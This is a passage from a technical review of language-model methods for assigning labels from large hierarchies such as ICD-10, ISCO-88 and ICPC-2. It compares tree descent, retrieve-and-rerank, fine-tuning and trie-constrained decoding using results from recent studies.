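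Boyle and colleagues caution against reading the lower levels the same way. Some codes end at the third level (the category) while others continue to the sixth, so each row of their results covers a different set of codes. Recall rises from 0.343 at the fourth level to 0.347 at the fifth, which would be impossible if both rows covered the same codes.

The descent does not cause all of the decline. Small distinctions are harder than large ones for any method, and accuracy can't be higher for leaves than for chapters, because a classifier that gets the leaf right also gets the chapter right. Accuracy also falls with depth in customs codes. *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first searches for about 40 candidate headings and then works down to the subheadings. With Qwen3.6-plus, the system got the first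 four digits right for 75.0% of the 632 products in a benchmark, and all six digits right for 64.2%.

Newer models can still fail to open the right branch. In *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding*, six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, could search the official index, browse the children of any code and read the guidelines. The researchers looked closely at injuries, which need several codes. For example, a patient who breaks a wrist in a fall needs one code for the fracture, others for the fall and sometimes one for the place where it happened. Of the injury codes the models missed, 66% had never appeared in any of their searches or browsing. The figure was 86% for codes giving the cause of the injury and 83% for codes giving the place. The guidelines call for a place code, but little in a typical note prompts a model to look for one.

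The models could submit only codes they had already found in the reference material, so they could not submit invented ones. However, between 74% and 95% of their wrong codes were ones they had looked up in full and submitted anyway. Access to the reference material still helped with rare codes, raising Claude Opus 4.6's F1 on them from 0.182 to 0.354.

### Keeping other branches open

If the first choice is often wrong, a program can keep the second and third choices for a while. In the customs system, the right four-digit heading was the top choice for 75.0% of products and among the top three for 91.5%. A program that commits to the top choice at that point therefore discards the right heading for 16.5% of products.

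eBay's engineers let the model's own scores decide how many branches to follow. In Duraj, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *A Chain-of-Thought Approach to Semantic Query Categorization in e-Commerce Taxonomies*, the task is to match a shopper's search to categories of goods. At each node, the model Mixtral-8x7B scores every child from 1 to 10 for relevance. The program keeps the children that stand out from their siblings and pass a minimum score. For "acoustic guitar", musical instruments scored 10 and none of the other 34 top-level categories scored above 4. Two levels further down, three kinds of guitar survived, and all three became answers.

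The search visited between 1.7% and 24.8% of the categories in eBay's tree, depending on the query. eBay compared it with a simple search that always returned the ten most similar categories. On about 1,000 queries with human judgments, the tree search had nearly three times the simple search's precision, averaged over queries, but its recall was 13.5% lower. Part of the gain in precision comes from the choice of comparison, because a method that must return ten categories will often be wrong when only a few apply.

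Duraj and colleagues chose scores partly because models did not reliably copy category names. When asked to pick a child category from a list, models from OpenAI and Google altered the name in about 4% of cases, and open models did so more often. Taxonomy hallucination can therefore occur at every step of a descent. If the program then substitutes the nearest real name, it can send the search down the wrong branch without anyone noticing.

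Another protection is to check each choice before acting on it. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HCRE*, measured how much such checks help. The task was to choose which of 277 relations holds between two entities (such as people or organisations) that appear in different documents. They used a language model to arrange these relations in a tree, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to go down it.

At each level the model picks a first and a second choice. In ICD-10, these might be the chapters for respiratory disease and infectious disease. The program then queries the model three more times, changing the list of options slightly each time. The first list replaces respiratory disease with that chapter's blocks, the second does the same for infectious disease, and the third replaces both. If at least two of the three answers are respiratory disease or one of its blocks, the program accepts the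 chapter and goes down a level. Otherwise it removes respiratory disease from the list and starts the level again.

| Method | Micro-F1 |
|---|---|
| All 277 relations in one list | 38.1 |
| Tree, without checks | 37.7 |
| Tree, with one check at each level | 39.4 |
| Tree, with three checks at each level | 45.4 |

The tree alone did not improve the choice of relation. Shorter lists made each decision easier, but errors at the upper levels appear to have cancelled the benefit. The tree did help the model detect whether there was any relation, and F1 on that task rose from 41.4 to 47.3. Most of the improvement came from the checks, which require at least four prompts per level instead of one. They also show the model part of the next level before it chooses.

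### A search that can turn back

In *Travel on the ICD Tree*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) built ToT-ICD, a system that lets a model go back after following a wrong branch, as a human coder can. They tested it on 560 Chinese hospital records covering 434 disease categories in 19 chapters of ICD-10. For each record, the model had to give one code for the main diagnosis, using the detailed Chinese edition of ICD-10.

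Xu and colleagues deliberately chose records that were harder than average. They favoured cases in which the history of the illness shared few words with the diagnosis, so that matching words would not be enough. They also had a language model rewrite every record to protect patients' privacy. In a check on 30 records, the rewriting raised the number of correct codes by between zero and three.

The model controls the search with five tools:

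- The first lists the children of a node.
- The second moves to one of those children. To use it, the model must quote evidence from the record and the coding rule that supports the move.
- The third checks whether the current node fits the record.
- The fourth goes back to a higher level.
- The fifth ends the search, and works only at a leaf, after at least one check.

One patient came to hospital with abdominal pain and bloody stools, and doctors removed a polyp from the duodenum, the first part of the small intestine. The model began in Chapter XI (diseases of the digestive system) and went down to K31.702, polyp of the duodenal bulb. The code exists and matches the surgeon's description. But the pathology report identified the polyp as an adenoma, and the tree's rules class adenomas as tumours and ordinary polyps as digestive diseases. The model went back up, entered Chapter II (neoplasms),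 and finished at D13.200, benign neoplasm of the duodenum. In Boyle and colleagues' search, it could have reached that code only if it had also selected neoplasms at the first step.

The rule was available because Xu and colleagues attached coding rules to the nodes they govern, and the program displays them when the model reaches those nodes. Another rule, in the chapter on circulatory diseases, gives angina priority over atherosclerosis as the main diagnosis. In one case, a patient with both conditions had a stent fitted. Models without the rule often chose atherosclerosis, while ToT-ICD, which had the rule, chose angina. Xu and colleagues did not measure how much the rules contributed across all 560 records.

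ToT-ICD also has a look-ahead search. When the model requests a node's children, it includes a short query. The program finds the 40 entries below that node most similar to the query and returns only the children that lead to them, along with the three closest leaves. In one obstetric case, the record mentioned grade III meconium staining of the amniotic fluid. Without look-ahead, the model followed the word "meconium" to O68.100, a code for a complicated delivery that doesn't specify the grade. With look-ahead, the search results showed at the outset that another branch contained O41.800x013, which specifies grade III, and the model took that branch instead.

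Xu and colleagues compared the descent, with and without look-ahead, to retrieve-and-rerank, a method that takes less computation. In retrieve-and-rerank, a search program finds the 40 codes most similar to the diagnosis and the model picks the best one. The figures are the percentage of records with exactly the right code.

| Model | Retrieve-and-rerank | Descent | Descent with look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
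| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 40.00 | 39.46 | 43.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.07 | 34.82 | 41.25 |
| Qwen3-Plus | 36.25 | 33.75 | 38.75 |
| Qwen3-32B | 36.85 | 26.25 | 35.00 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30.36 | 18.43 | 31.43 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.75 | 19.53 | 29.82 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 22.50 | 22.50 | 29.80 |
| Tokens per record | 32,000 | 323,000 | 408,000 |

The plain descent did not beat retrieve-and-rerank with any of the seven models, even though it could go back up the tree. With Qwen3-32B and the two smaller Qwen3 models, it was 10 to 14 percentage points worse. Adding look-ahead, which is itself a form of retrieval, put the descent ahead with five models, but not with Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-8B.

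Xu and colleagues conclude that the method suits strong models and that retrieve-and-rerank is safer for weak ones. The three strongest models all gained from the method, but Qwen2.5-14B, the weakest at retrieve-and-rerank, gained the most. General ability therefore does not fully explain which models benefit.

DeepSeek-V3.2's gain, from 40.00% to 43.75%, amounts to 21 more correct records out of 560. Xu and colleagues ran each configuration once, and the retrieve-and-rerank accuracy varied with the number of candidates. It was 40.00% with 40 candidates, 36.96% with 30 and 37.39% with 50. These differences are nearly as large as the gain from descending the tree. The agreement among five models is better evidence for the method than the size of any one model's gain.

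The descent with look-ahead used about 13 times as many tokens as retrieve-and-rerank, in 18 steps instead of 2. If these averages apply to DeepSeek-V3.2, each additional correct code required about 10 million tokens. Xu and colleagues argue that a wrong code can cost a hospital far more in rejected claims and audits than those tokens cost. That is plausible for expensive admissions, but they give no figure, and more than half of the codes were still wrong.

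Accuracy fell at each deeper level with both methods. With look-ahead, DeepSeek-V3.2 had the right chapter for 81.6% of records, the right three-character category for 65.4%, and the right full code for 43.75%. With retrieve-and-rerank, which picks a leaf directly, the figures were 78.8%, 63.6% and 40.0%. Because the two declines are so similar, most of the loss probably comes from the difficulty of the distinctions rather than from committing to a branch too early.

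### Does going step by step stop the model from adding details?

Xu and colleagues also claim that retrieve-and-rerank encourages over-specification because a similarity search favours labels with rich descriptions. They say an agent that must cite evidence for each move is less likely to make up a site or subtype. To test these claims, they sorted DeepSeek-V3.2's errors by type.

| Error | Retrieve-and-rerank | Descent | Descent with look-ahead |
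|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong disease | 164 | 160 | 153 |
| Added a detail that the record lacks | 68 | 53 | 57 |
| Missed a detail that the record gives | 45 | 57 | 44 |
| Mixed up details, such as left and right | 35 | 41 | 37 |
| Coded a past condition as the current one | 24 | 25 | 20 |
| Stopped before reaching a leaf | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Over-specification fell from 68 records to 57 with look-ahead and 53 without it. Chance could explain these drops of 11 and 15, because the standard error of each would be about 10 records if the methods' results were independent. The true uncertainty may be smaller because the methods coded the same records, so a proper test would compare their results record by record.

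Without look-ahead, the model also missed details in more records than with retrieve-and-rerank, 57 compared with 45. Added and missed details together affected 110 records with the plain descent and 113 with retrieve-and-rerank, so the model may simply have chosen vaguer codes. With look-ahead, the total fell to 101 because over-specification fell while missed details stayed level. That result is more encouraging, but the evidence that a descent reduces fabricated detail is still weak.

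About half of each method's errors came from choosing the wrong disease. A patient may have several illnesses, and the main diagnosis in this test was the one that used the most resources during the hospital stay. The tree can define each illness and supply priority rules, but the model has to work out from the record which illness the hospital mainly treated.

### Training a model to go down the tree

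A developer who can train the model can also improve each step by fine-tuning it on examples of correct descents. In *Graph-Constrained Policy Learning for Extreme Clinical Code Prediction*, Singh, Torres and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 5,000 such examples made from hospital records and their codes. For each record, a program traced the path from the root to every correct code and noted which children to select at each level.

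Their search opens all the selected nodes at one level together, so it takes about 12 to 14 turns however many codes the patient needs. The program accepts only selections from the children it has just displayed, so an invalid code is impossible.

On 1,000 test records, the trained model had a micro-F1 of 0.527. Before training, the same model scored 0.001, mainly because it could not follow the procedure. When the researchers replaced the tools with three simple lists to choose from, the untrained model scored 0.058. The trained model also beat the best of three conventional classifiers by 0.044 in micro-F1 and 0.157 in macro-F1. Again, the tree helped most with rare codes.

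Two features of the test make these figures look too favourable. The tree contained only the 15,761 codes that occurred in the researchers' collection of records, out of about 74,700 in the official list, so the model never had to reject the other 59,000. The conventional classifiers may also have performed below their best, since Boyle and colleagues cite a micro-F1 of 0.585 for the leading one on a different selection from the same hospital database.

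Singh and colleagues also tried dividing the descent among three specialist models, for chapters, subsections and final codes. They scored about the same as the single model, but the third specialist had to read every code under the chosen subsections in one prompt. For 28% to 32% of the test records, this list was too long for the model's context window, so the program cut off the end, which made some correct codes impossible to choose. The single model saw one level at a time, and its lists always fit. Reinforcement learning gave no benefit over further worked examples.

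An unopened branch is not always a mistake. In one example, a patient's reference codes were I10 (high blood pressure) and E78.5 (raised blood fats). The model found I10 but never opened the chapter that contains E78.5, and the test counted this as a miss. However, the discharge note did not mention blood fats, so a model that assigned E78.5 would have scored higher by adding an unsupported detail.

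### When the whole tree fits in one prompt

For a small tree, a developer can show the model everything at once instead of going down level by level. *Hierarchical Text Classification Using Black Box Large Language Models* (Yoshimura and Kashima, 2025) compared three ways of presenting a tree to GPT-4o mini (July 2024 version): giving the names of all the leaves, giving the full path to each leaf, and asking for one level at a time.

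The experiments used two datasets. One had 1,800 abstracts of scientific papers, with a tree of 7 fields and 136 topics. The other had 1,800 Amazon product reviews, with a tree of 6, 62 and 309 categories at its three levels. Each cell below gives the percentage of texts assigned the correct leaf and, in brackets, the average number of prompt tokens per text.

| Method | Papers, no examples | Papers, 20 examples | Reviews, no examples | Reviews, 20 examples |
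|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf names | 39.3 (833) | 43.4 (6,327) | 25.7 (1,337) | 39.2 (3,425) |
| Full paths | 40.1 (1,249) | 41.6 (6,822) | 49.1 (3,354) | 53.2 (5,575) |
| One level at a time | 40.5 (784) | 43.7 (11,755) | 43.6 (511) | 49.0 (6,473) |

The method made little difference to accuracy on the papers. On the reviews, full paths worked best and leaf names alone did much worse, perhaps because many leaf names are unclear without the categories above them. A conventional classifier trained on 1,250 examples got 57.1% of the papers right, well above GPT-4o mini, but only 37.7% of the reviews.

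On the reviews, the descent was slightly more accurate than full paths at the top level (84.7% compared with 81.7%, without examples) but less accurate in the middle of the tree. Once it had the right top category, it chose the right second-level category 68.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for full paths. On the papers, it was less accurate from the first step. GPT-4o mini was right 61.6% of the time when Yoshimura and Kashima asked it for the field directly, compared with 67.7% when it picked a topic from the complete list and a program looked up the field. The topics evidently helped the model understand what the fields contained, which is the kind of information that look-ahead supplies in a larger tree.

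Without examples in the prompt, going level by level used the fewest tokens of any method, because each prompt listed only a few options. With 20 examples it used the most, because the program had to repeat the examples at every level. On the reviews, the descent without examples used less than a sixth of the tokens that full paths did and was 5.5 percentage points less accurate.

Full paths took roughly ten tokens per leaf in the tree of product reviews. At that rate, a prompt listing all 73,000 assignable ICD-10-CM codes would need about 700,000 tokens per patient, more than the 408,000 that ToT-ICD used to go down the tree one level at a time.

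## What happens when candidates are retrieved and the model picks one?

Xu and colleagues compared their descent with retrieve-and-rerank, in which a search finds a short list of similar labels and the model picks one. This avoids wrong turns near the top of the tree, but the model can choose only from the labels the search finds.

### From a phrase to a code

A typical system has four steps:

1. A model extracts a phrase that needs a code, such as "back pain", from the input. Puts, Zegers and colleagues (2025), in *Developing an ICD-10 Coding Assistant*, used the small encoder RoBERTa for this step and GPT-4 to choose a code by its description.
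2. An embedding model turns the phrase into a vector, a list of numbers, so that phrases with similar meanings get similar vectors. The program has already done this for every description in its index.
3. The program fetches the k descriptions whose vectors are most similar to the phrase's. A common measure of similarity between vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them, u·v / (|u| |v|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction.
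4. The language model reads the phrase and the k candidates, then picks one or answers that none fits.

The index stores each code next to its description, so the model does not have to produce codes from memory. *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (2026) suggests how much this matters, in a test of a system that asks a simulated doctor questions to fill gaps in a note. The doctor had the official descriptions of the correct codes, but a filter removed the codes from its replies. Even with unlimited questions, the coding model reached a micro-F1 of only 0.44, because it still had to turn descriptions into codes from memory. Another system that looked codes up in an index scored higher.

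In one error, the model gave M54.50 where the reference code was M54.5. The model may not have invented this code, because the American edition replaced M54.5 with M54.50 and two other codes in October 2021.

Retrieval works best when the input nearly repeats a description. In *Large language models are good medical coders, if provided with tools*, Kwan (2024) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 single-term conditions. The model got 6% of the ICD-10-CM codes right on its own and 100% when it ranked the results of a search model that Kwan had trained on ICD-10-CM. Kwan acknowledges that real cases are more complex.

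### How much of the work the search engine does

The International Classification of Primary Care (ICPC-2) is a much smaller tree than ICD-10-CM, made for general practice. *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors* (de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues, 2025) used it to test 33 models on the last step of the pipeline. The inputs were 437 Brazilian Portuguese expressions that people had typed into a public ICPC-2 search engine.

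The index came from an official thesaurus and had 73,563 entries for 726 codes. About two-thirds of the entries were Portuguese expressions, an average of 67 per code, and most of the others were equivalent ICD-10 codes. For each expression to be coded, the search engine fetched between 10 and 200 entries. The model was instructed to return the best code, or an empty answer if no entry was good enough.

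Ten entries can cover fewer than ten codes. For "dor coluna" (spine pain), the list in the prompt contained only three codes: L02 for back pain, L03 for low back pain and L86 for sciatic pain.

A program that always took the first search result scored an F1 of 0.804. The table shows each model's F1 at its best list length. The first column covers all expressions. The second includes only those for which the search had found a relevant code, to simulate an ideal search engine.

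| Model | F1, actual search | F1, ideal search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 preview | 0.874 | 0.886 |
| o3 | 0.873 | 0.892 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.864 | 0.876 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.842 | 0.876 |
| GPT-4o | 0.807 | 0.813 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.796 | 0.828 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.754 | 0.777 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.512 | 0.528 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.049 | 0.049 |

Of the 33 models, 28 did better than taking the first search result, most of them by less than 0.05. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may choose better.

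This F1 is unusual because it counts a miss only when the model gives no answer. A program that always answers has perfect recall, however often it is wrong. The first search result's F1 of 0.804 corresponds to 294 correct codes out of 437, or 67%. GPT-4.5's precision and recall (0.815 and 0.942) imply that it got at most 339 right, or 78%. The model contributed more than the F1 scores suggest, but the search engine alone got at least 87% as many codes right as GPT-4.5.

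The same definition also lowers a model's score when it returns no code. With ten candidates to choose from, 82% of the codes GPT-4o returned were right, among the highest shares of any model. But it returned no code so often that its F1 was 0.765, below the score for always taking the first result. A hospital that sends unanswered cases to a human coder might still prefer GPT-4o to a model with a higher F1.

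De Almeida and colleagues also named GPT-4o without search results as a baseline but did not report its score. The benchmark therefore shows how much the models improved on search alone, but not how much better they did with search results than they would have from memory.

Most models nearly stopped inventing codes, and most also kept to the codes on the list. The smallest models had trouble following even the required format. Llama 3.2 1B followed it in only 1.5% of its responses, while every model with more than 4 billion parameters followed it in at least 93.9%. When the expression was "surdez" (deafness), Llama 3.2 1B wrote an essay stating that conductive deafness impairs the ability to drive. The Portuguese word "condução" means both conduction and driving. The essay ended with a correct code, H86, but in the wrong format.

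Supplying candidates can also introduce errors. The thesaurus lists thrombosis of the cerebral venous sinuses under N73, a code for neurological infections. When DeepSeek-R1 coded "trombose venosa cerebral", it chose N73, although the reference codes were for stroke and cerebrovascular disease. The code was valid and on the list, and the model's reasoning cited the thesaurus correctly.

### The ceiling that the search imposes

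Let R be recall at k, the share of inputs for which the right label is among the k candidates. Let A be the share of those inputs for which the model then picks it. If the model can answer only from the list, then:

accuracy = R × A

Since A cannot exceed 1, accuracy cannot exceed R, however good the model is.

An earlier study by De Almeida, van der Haring and colleagues, *International Classification of Primary Care (ICPC-2) and search engines*, gives values of R for several search methods. They tested the methods on 398 of the 437 expressions, after removing 39 that were unclear or in other languages. The last column is calculated by assuming that the model picks the correct code 90% of the time when it is among the candidates.

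| Search method | Relevant code in the top 10 (R) | Accuracy if A = 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Word matching (BM25) | 53.8% | 48.4% |
| Word matching, ignoring capitals and accents | 74.6% | 67.1% |
| Embeddings, text-embedding-3-small | 78.4% | 70.6% |
| Embeddings, text-embedding-3-large | 85.7% | 77.1% |

With plain word matching, even a perfect model would get only 53.8% right. Removing capitals and accents, which takes a few lines of code, raises this limit by 21 percentage points. With the best embeddings, improving the model from 90% to 95% would raise overall accuracy by only about 4 points. Word matching took about 0.014 seconds per search, compared with 0.35 seconds for the best embeddings, but it can't handle synonyms or spelling mistakes.

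A longer list raises R, but it can lower A by giving the model more wrong answers to choose from. The share of answers for which the right code was on the list equals the benchmark's precision on all expressions divided by its precision with an ideal search. The table covers only expressions that the model answered, which is probably one reason its first column of percentages is higher than the 85.7% above.

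| Model | Candidates | Right code on the list | Picked when on the list | Answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 preview | 20 | 96.7% | 83.0% | 80.3% |
| GPT-4.5 preview | 100 | 97.5% | 83.6% | 81.5% |
| o3 | 10 | 95.3% | 85.3% | 81.3% |
| o3 | 100 | 97.1% | 82.1% | 79.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10 | 93.1% | 79.6% | 74.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 95.5% | 72.8% | 69.5% |

GPT-4.5 and o3 performed about as well with the longer list, and the differences are small enough to be chance. Gemma 3 27B did worse because its poorer choices outweighed the gain from better coverage. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B had the largest drop in F1, from 0.51 with 10 candidates to 0.13 with 100. The best list length therefore depends on the model, and a developer has to measure it.

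A system can exceed the ceiling if the model may also answer from memory. If B is its accuracy when the search misses the right label, then:

accuracy = R × A + (1 − R) × B

*Extracting Medical Information From Unstructured Clinical Text Using Large Language Models* describes a system in which one model proposes a code, a search program fetches ten candidates, and a second model, MedGemma 4B, picks a replacement. If the best candidate's similarity is below 0.9, the system keeps the original code to avoid replacing a good code with a bad match. But the first model produced the original code from memory, so this rule can let an invented code through when the search finds nothing close.

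### Occupation coding: where the right label gets lost

In the ICPC-2 test, the retrieved candidates usually included the right code. Job descriptions are harder to search with because they are often short and ambiguous. In *Automatic Occupational Coding through Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Langezaal, van den Broek and colleagues (2026) tested a system called OPERAG on 36,062 job records from a study of lymphoma in eastern Asia. The records had a median length of ten words and gave details such as the job title, tasks, employer and employer's main product. The tree was ISCO-88, an international classification with 390 occupations at its most detailed level.

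OPERAG's index has one entry for each group in the tree, with its definition, tasks, examples, exclusions and coding notes. The system works in three stages:

1. An embedding search fetches the 30 entries most similar to the job record.
2. Qwen3-14B, a model that can run on an ordinary computer with a good graphics card, reads the 30 entries and a set of coding rules, and ranks the best five.
3. The same model picks one of the five.

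The program runs the second and third stages five times and takes a majority vote. The table shows how often the right code remained after each stage.

| Stage | Right code still available | Lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Search (30 candidates) | 87.8% | 12.2 points |
| Ranking (5 candidates) | 69.4% | 18.4 points |
| Final choice | 42.6% | 26.8 points |

Multiplying the three rates gives an overall accuracy of 0.878 × 0.790 × 0.614 = 0.426, or 42.6%. A perfect search would raise this only to about 48.5% if the other two rates stayed the same. Most of the loss came from the model's choices, so the similarity of the candidates was a bigger problem here than the limit set by the search.

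Even so, most of the accuracy came from the search, whose first result was right 34.5% of the time. Ranking raised this to 41.4%. The final choice and vote added only 1.2 points and required at least five more prompts per record.

OPERAG's score of 42.6% is higher than those of three older coding tools, which got between 17.7% and 26.0% of the same codes right, though they used only job titles. Human coders at different centres agreed with each other 51% to 56% of the time, so some of OPERAG's errors are probably cases in which experts would also disagree. The reference codes had also been converted through another classification, and the job descriptions had been translated from Chinese. Either step could cause mismatches.

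Some codes were almost impossible to find by similarity. "Administrative associate professionals not classified elsewhere" was the reference code for 4.9% of the records, but the search often missed it, and OPERAG classified only 1.5% of those records correctly. People had often described these jobs in general terms, such as "Director", that do not resemble the code's entry. Disease classifications also have many leftover categories for whatever the neighbouring categories exclude.

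Other codes depended on facts that the records lacked. OPERAG correctly identified only 2.3% of "Directors and chief executives", mostly choosing a type of general manager instead. The two groups differ in company size, which the records rarely gave and a better search of the tree could not supply. Langezaal and colleagues suspect that the human coders looked up the employers.

How much a wrong code matters depends on what the code is used for. Epidemiologists use these codes to estimate exposure to hazards such as dust and solvents, and many occupations have the same exposure, so a wrong code can still give the right estimate. OPERAG's codes correctly showed whether a worker was exposed in 89.9% to 98.6% of records, depending on the hazard. However, they identified only 72.7% of the workers who were exposed to aromatic solvents.

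### What the hierarchy adds to a flat list

The pipeline would work with a plain list of labels and descriptions, but a tree adds three things. The path above each label explains names that are unclear on their own. Broader categories can serve as answers when the input lacks detail. Branches let a program search part of the tree.

The evidence for paths comes from classification without a search step, where Yoshimura and Kashima found that full paths helped greatly with product reviews but hardly at all with scientific papers. Paths might also help a model choose among retrieved candidates, particularly where many leaves have similar names. It is unclear whether they would help the search find the right candidates, since a path adds the same words to every label in a branch.

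OPERAG's index includes broader groups, and the model sometimes chose the wrong level. It assigned 47.3% of the crop growers whom human coders had left in a general group (6110) to the more specific "Field crop and vegetable growers" (6111), even though it had the definitions of both groups. It was also sometimes too general, stopping at a broader group (7230) for 41.7% of mechanics of agricultural and industrial machinery (7233).

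The look-ahead in Xu and colleagues' system searches within a branch, but the system also differed from ordinary retrieval in other ways, such as letting the model turn back, so the results do not show how much the branches helped. Neither the ICPC-2 benchmark nor the OPERAG study compared its index with a version containing more or less of the hierarchy. It is therefore uncertain how much adding a tree improves a retrieval system, although the gain from an index with good descriptions is large.

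A tree's exclusion notes can harm the search. ICD-10's entry for the common cold mentions allergic rhinitis only to exclude it, but an embedding may capture the shared subject without capturing the exclusion. A search for allergic rhinitis could then return the common cold. Langezaal and colleagues warn that OPERAG's entries have this weakness, though they did not test a version without the exclusions. A developer could leave the exclusions out of the text used for searching and still show them to the model when it picks a candidate.

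### Codes from emergency departments

Most of these tests treat human codes as the right answers. A study by Klang and colleagues, summarised in the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, instead asked reviewers to compare human codes with a model's. The reviewers preferred the ICD-10-CM codes that GPT-4 assigned with retrieval to those that healthcare providers had assigned in emergency departments (p < 0.001). According to the review, retrieval also reduced invented codes and made the codes more specific.

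The p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation for the preference but does not measure how strong the preference was. A preferred code may also be wrong, and some of the more specific codes may have been over-specified. Still, the result suggests that accuracy measured against providers' codes can understate a classifier's quality, because any improvement on a provider's code counts as an error.

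### When there are few labels

A content moderation classifier may have only a few labels, such as "allowed", "harassment" and "hate speech". These all fit in the prompt, so a developer doesn't need to retrieve them. The developer can instead retrieve evidence about how to apply them, such as earlier posts with moderators' decisions or the relevant passage of the platform's policy.

Suppose a user posts an insult that could be harassment or a joke between friends. A program could fetch the five most similar posts from a store of past decisions and show them to the model with their labels. If the platform changes its rules, its staff can replace the examples without retraining the model.

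A failed search is less damaging here than in medical coding. All the labels remain available and the model can still answer correctly from the post alone, so B in the formula above can be well above zero. But a similar-looking post may have received its label for a reason that does not apply to the new one, or the old decision may be wrong. In either case, the model can misjudge the new post even if it chooses a valid label and cites a real precedent.

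## Can the output be restricted so that invalid labels cannot occur?

Constrained decoding prevents invalid labels because a program blocks every option outside the candidate list while the model is writing. Listing the candidates in the prompt does not guarantee that the model will choose one of them. Even with constrained decoding, a valid label can be the wrong one, and the restriction can make the model choose less accurately among valid labels.

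### How a trie blocks invalid labels

The program first stores all the valid labels in a trie, a tree in which each path from the root spells out one label, token by token. Labels that begin with the same tokens share the start of their path. In a trie of ICD-10 codes, J01.0 and J01.9 share a path up to the last digit. After "J01." the trie has a branch for 9 but none for 5, so the non-existent code J01.5 has no path.

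For each token, the program and the model go through these steps:

1. The model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary.
2. The program finds the current position in the trie and sets the probability of every token without a branch there to zero. This is the mask.
3. The program rescales the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one.
4. It picks a token and moves along that branch. With greedy choice, it always picks the most likely token.

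As a formula, the new probability of token yₜ, given the input X and the tokens so far, is:

P_trie(yₜ | X, y₁…yₜ₋₁) = P(yₜ | X, y₁…yₜ₋₁) × m(yₜ) / Σᵥ [P(v | X, y₁…yₜ₋₁) × m(v)]

Here m(v) is 1 if the trie has a branch for token v at this position and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The trie also needs an end marker after each complete label, so that the model can stop after J00 but not after J01, which has children. It needs a "none fits" label too, or the mask will force a wrong answer on inputs that don't belong anywhere in the tree.

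Masking requires a program that can change the model's probabilities. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) notes that masking works with any way of picking tokens, but not with commercial services that hide the probabilities. Some services now apply a mask themselves. Since 2024, OpenAI has offered an option that makes the output match a schema, in which a developer can list the permitted labels. The older "JSON mode" ensures only that the output is valid JSON, a common data format, so the output can still contain an invalid code such as J01.5.

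A trie of codes contains no descriptions, so the model still has to rely on what it learned in training about each code's meaning. A developer can avoid this by building the trie from the official descriptions and having the program look up the matching code afterwards.

### How the mask can change the answer

Suppose the only valid codes are 11, 12 and 25. For a certain input, the model gives 1 a probability of 0.6 as the first digit and 2 a probability of 0.4. After 1, it gives 0.90 to 9, 0.06 to 1 and 0.04 to 2. After 2, it gives 0.95 to 5.

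Both first digits can lead to a valid code, so the mask allows both, and greedy decoding picks 1. The mask then blocks 9, although the model gave it a 90% probability. The more probable of the remaining digits is 1, so the output is 11.

The model assigned the whole code 11 a probability of only 0.6 × 0.06 = 0.036, compared with 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38 for 25. The three valid codes have a total probability of 0.44, and dividing each code's probability by that total gives its probability given that the output is valid.

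| Code | Model's own probability | On condition that the code is valid | With step-by-step masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 (invalid) | 0.54 | 0% | 0% |
| 25 | 0.38 | 86% | 40% |
| 11 | 0.036 | 8% | 36% |
| 12 | 0.024 | 5% | 24% |

According to *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024), the underlying problem is that masking commits to the start of an output even when its most probable continuations are all errors. *AdapTrack* (2025) defines the ideal result as one that preserves the ratio between the probabilities of any two valid outputs. The model gave 25 more than ten times the probability of 11, but masking makes the two almost equally likely.

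Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, demonstrated the effect with a real model. They asked Mixtral-8x7B for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1, which it produced about 90% of the time. They then applied a mask that allowed any five-digit string starting with 1, but only one starting with 0, 00000. The share of outputs ending in 1 fell to 30%, because whenever the model began with 0, the mask forced it to write four more zeros.

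### Remedies for the distortion

Beam search keeps several partial labels at each step instead of one. If it keeps two, the program retains both 1 and 2 as first digits, completes both and finds that 25 has the higher probability. The program should compare the model's original probabilities (0.38 for 25 and 0.036 for 11) rather than the rescaled ones (0.40 and 0.36), because rescaling can change which label ranks first. For example, if the first digits had probabilities of 0.65 for 1 and 0.35 for 2, the rescaled probabilities would be 0.39 for 11 and 0.35 for 25, although the original probability of 25 would still be more than eight times that of 11. Beam search can also drop the right label early if its first tokens have low probabilities.

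Scoring whole labels avoids both problems. The program calculates the model's probability for every complete label and picks the most probable one. This is exact, but it requires the model's probabilities at every branching point in the trie, which takes thousands of calculations per patient for ICD-10-CM. The method is practical for a small tree or for a few dozen candidates from a search.

Grammar-aligned decoding instead corrects each step by multiplying each token's probability by c before rescaling. Here c is the chance that the model, without any mask, would go on to finish a valid label after that token. In the example, c is 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.10 after the digit 1 and 0.95 after the digit 2. The weights are therefore 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.06 for 1 and 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38 for 2, and rescaling them gives 2 the correct probability of 86%.

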